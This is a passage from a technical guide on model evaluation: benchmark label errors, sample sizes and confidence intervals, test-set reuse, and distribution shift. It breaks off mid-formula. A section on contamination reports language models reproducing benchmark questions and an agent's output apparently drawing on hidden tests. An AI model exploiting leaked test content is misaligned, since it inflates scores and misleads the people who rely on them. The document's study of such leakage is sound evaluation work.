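The flagging algorithm relies on most labels being right. In the document benchmark, the same mistakes, such as memos labelled as letters, recur throughout the training and test data, so a model learns them and confidently predicts the wrong labels. Larson and Leach therefore had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages, which took about two years. They judged 10.5% of the labels wrong: 5.2% of the pages fit no category, 3.8% belong in a different one and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate was 31% for letters and 1.5% for resumes.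 An earlier estimate from 1,000 pages per category was less than a percentage point lower, so most projects could check a sample instead.

The best published accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If the test pages are typical of the whole collection, a program that always chose the right category would be marked wrong on at least the 3.8% of pages that are mislabeled. A program that scores 98.8% must therefore match at least two thirds of those wrong labels.

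*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that label errors also spread, because developers of new language-model benchmarks copy labels from old ones. Land used the pattern of models' results on each item to flag suspicious ones, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading reward model, which scores the quality of answers, matched 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models matched 38%. The leading model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

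### Labels from language models

A language model can label images far more cheaply than people can, and it can also check people's labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a set of paired answers in which people had marked the better one. It flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed that 191 of those were labeled wrong. The number fell to 118 when a majority of several language models had to agree. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong, so the number of errors found depends partly on the choice of checker.

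A language model's labels therefore need a correction before they can support an accuracy figure. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 random images, and the detector agrees with 93% of its labels. People and the language model then both label another 500 random images. The detector is right on 465 of these by the language model's labels, but on only 450 by the human labels. That is a difference of 3 points, so the corrected estimate is

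93% − 3% = 90%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It assumes only that the 500 images are a random sample, and nothing about how accurate the language model is. If the two sets of labels led to different verdicts on 25 of the 500 images, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 points from the 500 human labels alone. Adding the language model's 10,000 labels would therefore reduce the margin as much as adding about 360 human labels. The reduction would be larger if the language model agreed with people more often.

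An older correction estimates how common something is. Suppose the language model reports a person in 5% of images, and a human check shows that it does so in 90% of images that contain a person and 1% of images that don't. The true share of images with a person is then (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 4.5%. This correction is fine for weighting groups in a sample but less suitable for measuring a detector's accuracy, because the detector and the language model may both be wrong on the same dark images.

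### Fixing the analysis before looking at results

Before running the detector, the maker should write down the number of images, the measure, the slices, the threshold, the pass mark and the rule for excluding images. Suppose the plan allows 38 misses among 1,000 people and the detector misses 45. An engineer then finds ten of the misses so blurred that counting them seems unfair. Without them, the detector misses 35 of 990 and passes. But nobody looked for blurred images among the 955 people it found, and the real doorbells will keep producing blurred images.

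*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule for removing questions matters, even when there is good reason to remove them. Physicists re-examined questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 apparent failures were due to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading software. In one case, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

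The physicists removed flawed questions from the physics section of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, which left 116 of the original 202. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the flawed questions no longer counted against it. It did not get more questions right, with about 96 correct answers before the removal (47.3% of 202) and about 91 after (78.7% of 116).

Removing broken questions is reasonable, but the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Flawed questions on which it happened to match a wrong reference answer could remain, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high. The rise from 61.0% to 87.2% on a condensed matter theory benchmark is more convincing, because the physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one. A maker that reviews its labels after a test should check a random sample of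 the successes as well as the failures.

### How many examples a guarantee needs

Suppose a program makes no errors on n independent examples. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim an error rate of at most ε with failure probability δ, the maker needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε and δ both at 5%, n is 59, because 0.95^59 is about 0.0485. If δ stays at 5%, n rises to 299 when ε is 1% and to 2,995 when ε is 0.1%. At this 95% confidence level, n is close to 3/ε.

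The smallest test is cheap but fails many good programs. A program with a true error rate of 2% easily meets a 5% limit, yet it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 examples without an error. A larger test can allow a few errors and still give the same guarantee, as these exact binomial calculations show:

| Errors allowed | Examples for a 5% limit | Chance that a program with a 2% error rate passes the 5% limit | Examples for a 1% limit |
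|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 76% | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 92% | 1,693 |

The maker has to choose a row in advance, since adding images after each failed test until one passes would void the guarantee.

The doorbell has three limits of 5% on misses and one of 1% on false alarms, each with a δ of 1.25%. If the test allows no errors, it needs 86 images of people by day, 86 of people by night, 86 of children and 437 without a person. On the busy road, finding 86 images of people means checking about 4,300 random ones. For most slices, then, finding the rare cases takes more work than any other part of building the test.

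### Estimating accuracy within a margin

Sometimes the maker wants to know the accuracy itself and not only whether it clears a limit. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true accuracy is. For n independent results, each right or wrong, the measured accuracy Â and the true accuracy A satisfy

P( |Â − A| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

For a margin t of one percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it, n is ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,445.

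That is more than most projects need, because the inequality allows for the worst case. Results vary most when the accuracy is 50% and much less when it is 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the accuracy at which a result at least as bad would have the same chance. With this interval, a margin of about one percentage point requires roughly 2,000 examples when the program is right 95% of the time, and about 9,700 when it is right half the time.

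In small tests the confidence interval can be very wide. Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Anatomy*, report a classifier that recognised autism from brain scans with 95.0% accuracy on 60 people. That is 57 correct answers, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 86.1% to 99.0%, and each answer moves the score by 1.67 percentage points. They acknowledge limits in their data, for example that another reported accuracy, 84.0%, cannot come from 60 people, because 50 correct answers give 83.3% and 51 give 85.0%.

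Many researchers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution:

Â ± 1.96 × √( Â(1 − Â)/n ).

If a program answers 57 of 60 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If all 60 answers were right, the interval would have no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over programs of every quality. For a program with a true accuracy of 95%, the figure calculated from the binomial distribution is about 88%. Anglin ran similar simulations with smaller samples, and in some of them the figure fell to 60% or below.

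Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works for thousands of examples, but they would still replace it because better methods are just as easy to use. They recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 57 correct out of 60, the Wilson interval is 86.3% to 98.3%. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide, but the extra width is worth having for a certificate because the interval contains the true value at least as often as stated. The Wilson interval can fall slightly short of the stated rate for some accuracies.

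These formulas don't apply to F1, because it is not a simple proportion. To handle this, Anglin adds one imaginary example to each of the four combinations of answer and label, then resamples the data many times to see how much F1 varies.

In all these calculations, n is the number of examples used to compute the measure. Anglin calculates that a test needs about 145 positive examples to estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points.

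### Could theory replace the held-out examples?

Learning theory can bound a program's true error without held-out data, using its error on the training data plus a penalty for how flexible the program is. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) compared this kind of bound with one based on held-out points, using a straight-line classifier and the same simulated data, two classes of points on a plane. With 5,000 points, the true error rate was about 22.0%. At a nominal confidence of 95%, the held-out bound was 23.9% on average, and the learning theory bound was 44.1%.

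With 500 points the theoretical bound was 82.7%, and with 200 or fewer it was 100%, which is uninformative. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every line that training might have chosen, while a held-out test measures only the line it did choose. Modern networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of three, and the classical version of this bound is normally useless for them.

The comparison slightly overstates the held-out method's advantage. Gorriz used cross-validation, which trains five classifiers and tests each on a different fifth of the data, so every point is tested once. The five classifiers share most of their training data, and the result describes their average performance rather than that of one finished program. If the maker held back 1,000 of the 5,000 points for a single test, Hoeffding's one-sided margin would be 3.9 percentage points. The bound would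 then be about 26%, still far below 44.1%.

### When examples are not independent

All the sample sizes so far assume independent examples. If the examples come in groups of B, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)).

If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 images of people from 50 visits, with 20 images per visit, carry about as much information as 345 independent images. If ρ is 0.5, which seems plausible when the same person stands in the same light, the equivalent is about 95. Collecting more images from the same visits hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed the number of visits divided by ρ.

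The maker can estimate ρ from the results and use the effective size in the interval formulas. Anglin found that the interval has to be wider still when there are only a few groups, because the estimate depends on so few people. It is simpler to take one image per visit, as in the doorbell requirement.

### The Kinyarwanda triage project

A requirement can measure the wrong thing. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt in Rwanda to build a program that reads a patient's own description of a problem in Kinyarwanda, the country's main language, and classifies it as critical, urgent or routine. The specification called for a million examples, which software produced in 130 seconds.

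It did so by wrapping a small number of sentences in different greetings, times and closing remarks. One sentence about a fever with a rash became 446 rows, all with the same label. The rebuilt collection had 165 distinct phrases behind its 330,000 rows. The requirement for a million rows covered only the number of rows, which took almost no effort to increase this way. Another part of the same specification required at least 3,000 distinct phrases per language and allowed at most 50 rows from each phrase, so a million rows within that limit would have needed 20,000 phrases. Bayizere estimates that clinicians would need 660 to 990 hours to write the missing 19,835.

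The evaluation set had the same weakness. Its 17,942 rows were built from nine sentences, and one sentence accounted for half of them. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the rows would be equivalent to fewer than 90 independent examples. An earlier version was worse, because every row in one of its evaluation splits came from a phrase that was also in the training data. A field in one file had recorded this overlap from the start, but nobody had read it.

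The test also had a poor pass mark. A model passed if it found at least 95% of the critical cases, a natural choice when missing one could be fatal. One model passed with 97.5%, but it labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent rows as critical. Its precision on critical cases was 53.37%, slightly below the 53.49% it would have achieved by labelling every critical and urgent row as critical. A better model that still recognised all three classes failed the test.

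Bayizere replaced the pass mark with three conditions. Recall on critical cases must still be at least 95%. The average F1 over the three classes must be above 2/3, because a model that never correctly identifies one of the classes scores zero on it and cannot average more than 2/3. Precision on critical cases must be at least 10 points above that of a model that labels every critical and urgent row, but no routine ones, as critical. The 10 points are a placeholder until a clinician decides how much over-triage a clinic can tolerate.

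The project then calculated how many distinct sentences a test would need. The requirement for overall accuracy was 82%. If the true accuracy is 86%, a test with 710 sentences has at least an 80% chance of producing a Clopper-Pearson interval whose lower end is above 82%. For recall on critical cases, the requirement was 91%, and the test would need 365 critical sentences if true recall is 95%. The closer a program's true performance is to the requirement, the more data it takes to show that the program meets it. A true recall of 93% would need 1,535 critical sentences, while 97% would need only 145.

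Critical cases classified as routine also had to stay below 1%. For a test with no such errors, Bayizere gives a size of 368 examples, compared with the 299 derived above, because Bayizere uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% for each end. If the true rate is assumed to be 0.2%, so that an occasional error is likely, the required size rises to 720. None of these figures allows for related sentences, so Bayizere describes them as minimums.

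This single-author project has no clinical validation. One person assigned every label, no clinician has reviewed the labels, and Bayizere found no accepted standard for judging urgency from a patient's written message alone. Nine sentences are too few to show how well any of the models would work. However, the flaws in the requirement and the pass mark are arithmetical and do not depend on the quality of the labels.

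### Failures too rare to test for

The 3/ε rule is hard to satisfy when failures have to be very rare. To support a limit of one error in a million, a program must handle about three million labelled examples without an error. At five seconds per image, labelling them would take more than 4,000 hours. The labels would also need to be wrong far less often than once in a million, and no dataset described here comes close to that accuracy.

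Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Systems such as aircraft controls may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take 34 years.

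The maker could try to avoid testing on three million examples by combining several programs, but this relies on the programs failing independently. If two detectors each miss one person in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that separately written programs may not fail independently. The maker could check this by testing the pair together, but that would take the same three million examples.

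Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

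Ten years later, a commercial fleet had nearly covered that distance. Waymo's own safety analysis included more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). But Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, while companies keep changing their software.

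The mileage is much more informative about more frequent failures. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and injuries are common enough to compare. Deaths are too rare, because estimating a death rate to within a fifth of its value would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

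## Using an evaluation set more than once

Once the doorbell's maker has paid for its labelled images, it will want to reuse them to test every new version of the detector. The sample sizes worked out so far don't allow for this, because they are based on the assumption that the maker chose the program without knowing how it would do on those images. A program built with knowledge of earlier test results is no longer independent of the test data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

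### Picking the best of many

Suppose a program decides whether an image shows a person by flipping a coin. It has a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 images right. If the maker tests 100 such programs on those images, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets 60 or more right. With 1,000 programs, there is an 83% chance that at least one gets 65 or more right. All of these programs have a true accuracy of 50%, so the highest scorer will probably get about 50% of new images right.

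A pass mark also becomes easier to meet by chance when the maker tests several detectors on the same evaluation set. A detector with a true error rate just above 5% has about a 4.8% chance of making no errors on 59 images. If the maker tests twenty such detectors and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

The maker can correct for this if it fixes the list of programs before testing any of them. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k measured accuracies is off by t or more is at most k times the limit for a single program:

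P( at least one of the k accuracies is off by t or more ) ≤ 2k exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2t²),

where a single program would need only ln(2/δ) on top. For a margin of one percentage point and a δ of 5%, one program takes about 18,400 images, 100 programs take 41,500, and a million take 87,500. Testing a million programs therefore needs less than five times as many images as testing one.

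*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used the same kind of correction to test 315 rules for when an image classifier should abstain. Each rule combines one of five measures of doubt, one of 21 thresholds and one of three sample sizes. Gogulapati fixed all the rules before looking at the labels used to test them. Each rule had to pass at a δ of 0.05/315, or about 0.016%, to keep the failure probability for the whole family at 5%.

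The classifier is right on 92.9% of images, and the target was an error rate of at most 5% among the answers it gives. Using 1,000 labelled images, the procedure selected a rule that answered 84.8% of 10,000 new images and got 2.05% of those answers wrong. This error rate is well below 5% largely because the procedure is cautious. On the labelled images, the selected rule made 15 errors in 846 answers, or 1.8%. The upper limit on its error rate would have been about 2.7% if it had been the only rule tested, but it was 4.0% because 315 rules were tested. Rules that answered more images had limits above 5%, so the program withheld about 1,500 answers on the new images, of which roughly two thirds were correct.

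Reusing an evaluation set is a bigger problem when the set is small. A single rule needs 59 answers without an error to support a 5% limit on its error rate, while a rule chosen from 315 candidates needs 171. With only 250 labelled images, no rule could pass for two of the five measures, so the procedure returned "not certified" for them. These results come from one network trained once, but the sample-size calculation is the same for any network.

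### When each choice depends on the last result

Few teams decide in advance which programs to test. They test a program, look at the result, change something and test again, so each new program depends on the evaluation set through the earlier results.

Suppose each test returns only "pass" or "fail", and the developers use the result to choose which program to build next. There are then two possible second programs, four possible third ones, and so on. Over H tests there are about 2^H possible programs, and the guarantee has to cover all of them, although the developers build only H. Replacing k with 2^H makes the logarithm grow in proportion to the number of tests. For 32 tests with a one-point margin and a δ of 5%, the developers need about 129,000 images, compared with 36,000 for 32 programs fixed in advance.

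An exact score reveals much more than a pass or fail. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which a public leaderboard shows how well each team's answers match a hidden set of labels. Without looking at the questions, the attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52% and the vote about 57%, although the vote's true accuracy would still be 50%.

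Honest analysts can also overfit to held-out data by using it to select features. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated data with 10,000 random features and random labels. They took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new examples.

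Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits what developers learn from each test. It compares a program's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are within about 4 points of each other, the developers get only the training accuracy, which they already knew. If they differ by more, the developers get the held-out accuracy with random noise added. The algorithm stops returning results after a fixed number of these noisy results. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

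The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. By the proof's formula, 100 tests with a margin of 5 points, a failure probability of 5% and a budget of one would require about 5.5 million held-out examples. Counting pass/fail histories, as above, would require about 15,000 for the same number of tests. Thresholdout's advantage is that it allows an extremely large number of tests, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

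The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm, suits competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a team can improve its published score at most about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the evaluation set. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically from the data. Their attack inflated this version's published score only slightly, and on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. But a participant can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

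### ease.ml/ci

Software teams often use continuous integration, in which every change to a program triggers a set of automatic tests. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, adapted this practice to learned programs. A team writes an acceptance condition in a short script, such as

n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01,

where n is the accuracy of the new model (not a number of examples) and o is the accuracy of the old one. A condition may also use d, the share of predictions that differ between the two models. The script also sets the reliability, the number of tests, and whether the developers see the results.

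The condition requires a gain of more than 2 points, measured to within 1 point. It is therefore true if the measured gain is above 3 points, false if it is below 1 point, and unknown in between. When the result is unknown, the system rejects the model in "fp-free" (free of false positives) mode and accepts the model in "fn-free" (free of false negatives) mode. A team that wants to avoid releasing a worse model would choose "fp-free" mode, though this would also mean rejecting some real improvements.

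A reliability of 0.999 means that δ is 0.001 for the whole series of tests, so in fp-free mode the system has at most a 0.1% chance of ever accepting a model that breaks the condition. Reliability does not measure the model's accuracy. A model that is right only 70% of the time could pass with a reliability of 0.999 if the old model was right 65% of the time.

The basic method, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, needs many labels. At a reliability of 0.999 and a tolerance of one percentage point, 32 tests of a single accuracy require 51,868 labels if the developers never see the results and 145,443 if they do. Comparing two accuracies when the developers see the results requires 595,633 labels, because the tolerance has to cover the errors in both estimates. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day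 at two seconds per label.

Comparing a new version of a model with the old one takes fewer examples when the two agree on most inputs, as they usually do. If both give the same answer to an image, they are either both right or both wrong, so the image contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. When at most 10% of answers change, the measured difference therefore varies much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. At a reliability of 0.9999, 32 comparisons with feedback then require about 67,000 examples instead of 641,684. Checking that at most 10% of answers changed requires no labels, because it only compares the two models' outputs.

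People then need to label only the examples on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues estimate that each new model requires about 2,200 labels, or three hours' work at five seconds per label. But their formula has no term for the number of tests, so the estimate covers only a single comparison. To keep the guarantee over 32 comparisons with feedback, the team would have to label the disagreements among all 67,000 examples. There could be up to 6,700 of these per model, though some would already have labels from earlier tests.

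The system counts the tests and prompts the team for a new evaluation set when the planned number is used up. Developers can then use the old set as validation data. A team can also choose to replace the set as soon as a model passes, which is the best option when passes are rare. Until a model passes, the developers have seen only failures, so only one history of results is possible at each step, and testing 32 models in turn requires no more labels than testing 32 models fixed in advance.

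Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models a team had built for a competition on recognising emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labels for a tolerance of 2 points, but the improved one needed 4,713, fewer than the 5,509 the organisers had published. The system ended up with the second-to-last model. This choice was consistent with the test results, although the developers would have wanted the system to accept the last model.

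### How much harm reuse does in practice

The mathematics covers the worst case, and ordinary use seems to do much less harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants see their score on one part of the test set, the public part, each time they submit. The site uses the other, private part once, to decide the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their scores on the private part would be lower.

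Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting from repeated use of a test set. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or with test data that had not been split at random. One such competition received 3,528 submissions on a test set of 500 examples, of which 400 were public.

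Blum and Hardt offer the explanation that participants in effect follow the Ladder's rule themselves when they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest program clearly beats their previous best. Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit. The study is therefore better evidence about people trying to build good programs than about people trying to exploit the scores.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the usual rule against using test scores to choose models. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and picked one version by its validation score and another by its test score. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending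 on the model and task. The best-ranked model on each task stayed the same when they picked by test score for every model, but when they did so for only one model at a time, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival that they would otherwise have trailed.

These results are reassuring for researchers who only want to know which model is better. But an accuracy requirement depends on the accuracy figure itself, and inflating it by one point would make a detector with a 6% error rate appear to meet a 5% limit. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only random settings, and they note that methods that learn from earlier test results could inflate accuracy more.

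### Test questions in the training data

Language models can overfit more directly, by training on the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Training text collected from the web may include a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Fine-tuning examples may resemble the benchmark, and some developers deliberately include its questions to raise their scores. The formulas above limit what developers can learn from scores, so they offer no protection when the model has trained on the answers.

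An early measurement came from Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a public benchmark about common misconceptions, and called the new set a retro-holdout because they made it after the benchmark's release. They checked that the new questions were hard to tell from the old ones. Models older than the benchmark scored about the same on both. People asked to pick the new question out of three were right 31% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. A trained classifier and a comparison of the questions' meanings also showed no clear difference.

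Of the 20 models tested, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. The check for a difference in difficulty found none, but it could have missed a small one, since the margin of error for one of the older models was 8 points. The new questions may therefore have been slightly harder, which could explain a gap of a few points but is less likely to explain a gap of 16 points.

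*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure to an evaluation set's answers. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each. Nothing in the tasks indicated which answer was right, so a model that had not seen the answers could only guess, and scored about 25%. Singh trained one version of each model on the answers to half of the tasks and another version on the answers to the other half. Singh could then compare results on the same task with and without exposure, so the task's difficulty could not affect the comparison.

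Exposure to the answers during training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the names and structure of the data or functions. Rewriting a public question therefore does not remove the effect of having trained on its answer. The training data contained each answer 64 times, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from a public score to correct for exposure.

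By November 2026, some models had reproduced test questions on a large scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models before their final training as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one question, and could keep generating text after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then produced other questions from the same benchmark with their reference answers. In total, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. One of the programming problems included the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

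Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. The lower score is not an estimate of its ability either, because the model might have solved many of those problems without having seen them, and it may have learned other questions that it did not reproduce.

The same work found signs of leakage in AI agents. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with 1 for its predecessor. In a separate check, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece of choral music. This evidence is weaker than the word-for-word copies because an automatic judge produced the counts and many textbooks list standard vocal ranges.

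The obvious defence is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions, on the grounds that contamination can sometimes be detected but never undone. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes another option, in which a trusted third party holds the questions and runs the tests. Outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes, which is a real drawback because public benchmarks contain many wrong labels. For a company choosing a language model, a few hundred private questions from its own customers are probably better evidence than a high score on a famous benchmark.

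### Rules for access, replacement and reporting

Developers should tune on validation data and have no access to the evaluation set. Someone outside the development team should hold it, run the tests and return only a pass or a fail. Seeing the images a detector missed, even once, gives developers far more information than a pass or a fail, because they can then correct its errors on those particular images. If the program uses a language model hosted by another company, the contract should forbid that company from training on the test questions.

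Before collecting an evaluation set, the maker should decide how many tests it must support. For each of its 5% limits, the doorbell's maker needed 86 images without an error to test one version. If it expects to test up to ten versions and will replace the set after the first pass, it needs 131. If it wants to keep using the set for all ten, even after a pass, and let the developers see the result of every test, it needs 221. It should replace the set early if the images leak or a developer sees the results for individual images. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and turning each one into validation data after it is used.

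A certificate should state how many programs the maker tested on the set, what the developers learned from each test, and how the maker allowed for this in δ. If the maker used the set for tuning, the maker should disclose this and claim no guarantee from the set. For a language model, the certificate should also give the date the questions first became public and the cutoff date of the model's training data. The number of programs tested is the easiest of these to omit, but without it a reader can't tell whether a detector passed on the first attempt or passed by luck because the maker tested twenty.

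## Checking whether the result holds on different data

Suppose the doorbell's maker has drawn a random sample of images, labelled it carefully, tested the doorbell on it once and passed. The maker then starts selling the doorbell in a country with snowy winters, where it has no test images. The certificate covers images like those from the old customers. How far it applies to the new customers depends on how their images differ from the old ones, and a test on the old images cannot measure that difference.

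### Why a test on one distribution sets no limit on another

Let P be the tested distribution and Q the new one. Suppose detector A is right on every image, and detector B gives the same answers as A except on images with snow, where it gives the opposite answer. If P contains no snow, A and B get identical results on every test the maker could run on images from P, however large. If Q consists of snowy images, B is wrong on all of them. Any error limit for Q that the maker worked out from the test results would have to hold for both detectors, so the only safe limit is 100%.

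Adding a small fraction of snowy images to P would hardly help. If one image in 10,000 contains snow, a test on 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of including none. B's true error rate on P would be 0.01%, so a certificate that its error rate on P is below 5% would be correct, but B would still fail on every image from Q.

Training can produce something like detector B because it rewards right answers only on the training data. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites speech recognition systems that got 4% of words wrong for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian accents.

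The maker can say more if it knows how much more common each kind of image becomes. If no combination of image and correct answer is more than c times as likely under Q as under P, then

err_Q(h) ≤ c × err_P(h),

where err is the program's true error rate on each distribution. For example, suppose night images rise from 10% of the total to 50%, while the night images themselves look the same as before, and so do the day images. Then c is 5, and a 5% error rate can rise to at most 25%. A detector that is always right by day and wrong on half of the night images would reach that limit exactly. Snow that never occurs in P makes c infinite, and the limit disappears.

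Setting separate error limits for day and night avoids this problem. If the error rate is at most 5% on each, it is at most 5% on any mixture of the two. Setting a limit for each named slice of the data therefore protects a requirement against changes in the slices' proportions, but not against conditions that nobody named.

### Bounds based on the distance between distributions

A more general bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event:

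|err_P(h) − err_Q(h)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes inequalities of this form as the classical answer to how accuracy carries over. The bound holds because "the program is wrong" is an event, so its probability cannot change between P and Q by more than the largest change for any event. In the night example the distance is 0.4, so the bound allows an error rate of 45%, although the true maximum is 25%. If P and Q have no images in common, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

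The distance is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of 1,000 photographs will almost never share a photograph, even if both come from the same camera. The event "this is one of the photographs in the first sample" then has a frequency of 100% in the first sample and 0% in the second, so the estimated distance is 1 when the real distance is 0.

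Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a distance that considers only the mistakes a given family of programs could make. For tasks with two possible answers, their bound is

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

- err_P(h) is the error rate on the old distribution, which an ordinary test estimates.
- ½ d(P, Q) compares how often two programs from the family disagree with each other on P and on Q, and takes the largest difference over all pairs. If some pair of detectors disagrees on 2% of the old images and 30% of the new ones, this term is at least 28 percentage points. Estimating it takes images from Q but no labels.
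- λ is the lowest total, err_P + err_Q, that any single program in the family can achieve. It is small if one program could do well on both distributions.

λ includes an error rate on Q, so it can't be measured without labels from Q, however many unlabelled images are available. Suppose the old labelling rules counted people on the pavement, but a new customer wants no alerts about them. In 20% of the images, the only people are on the pavement. The images have not changed, so d is 0, but a detector that was perfect under the old rules now gives the wrong answer for 20% of them. In the bound, all of this error falls under λ, because any detector must be wrong about those images under either the old rules or the new ones.

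Even the distance that needs no labels takes a lot of data. The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error,

4 × √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

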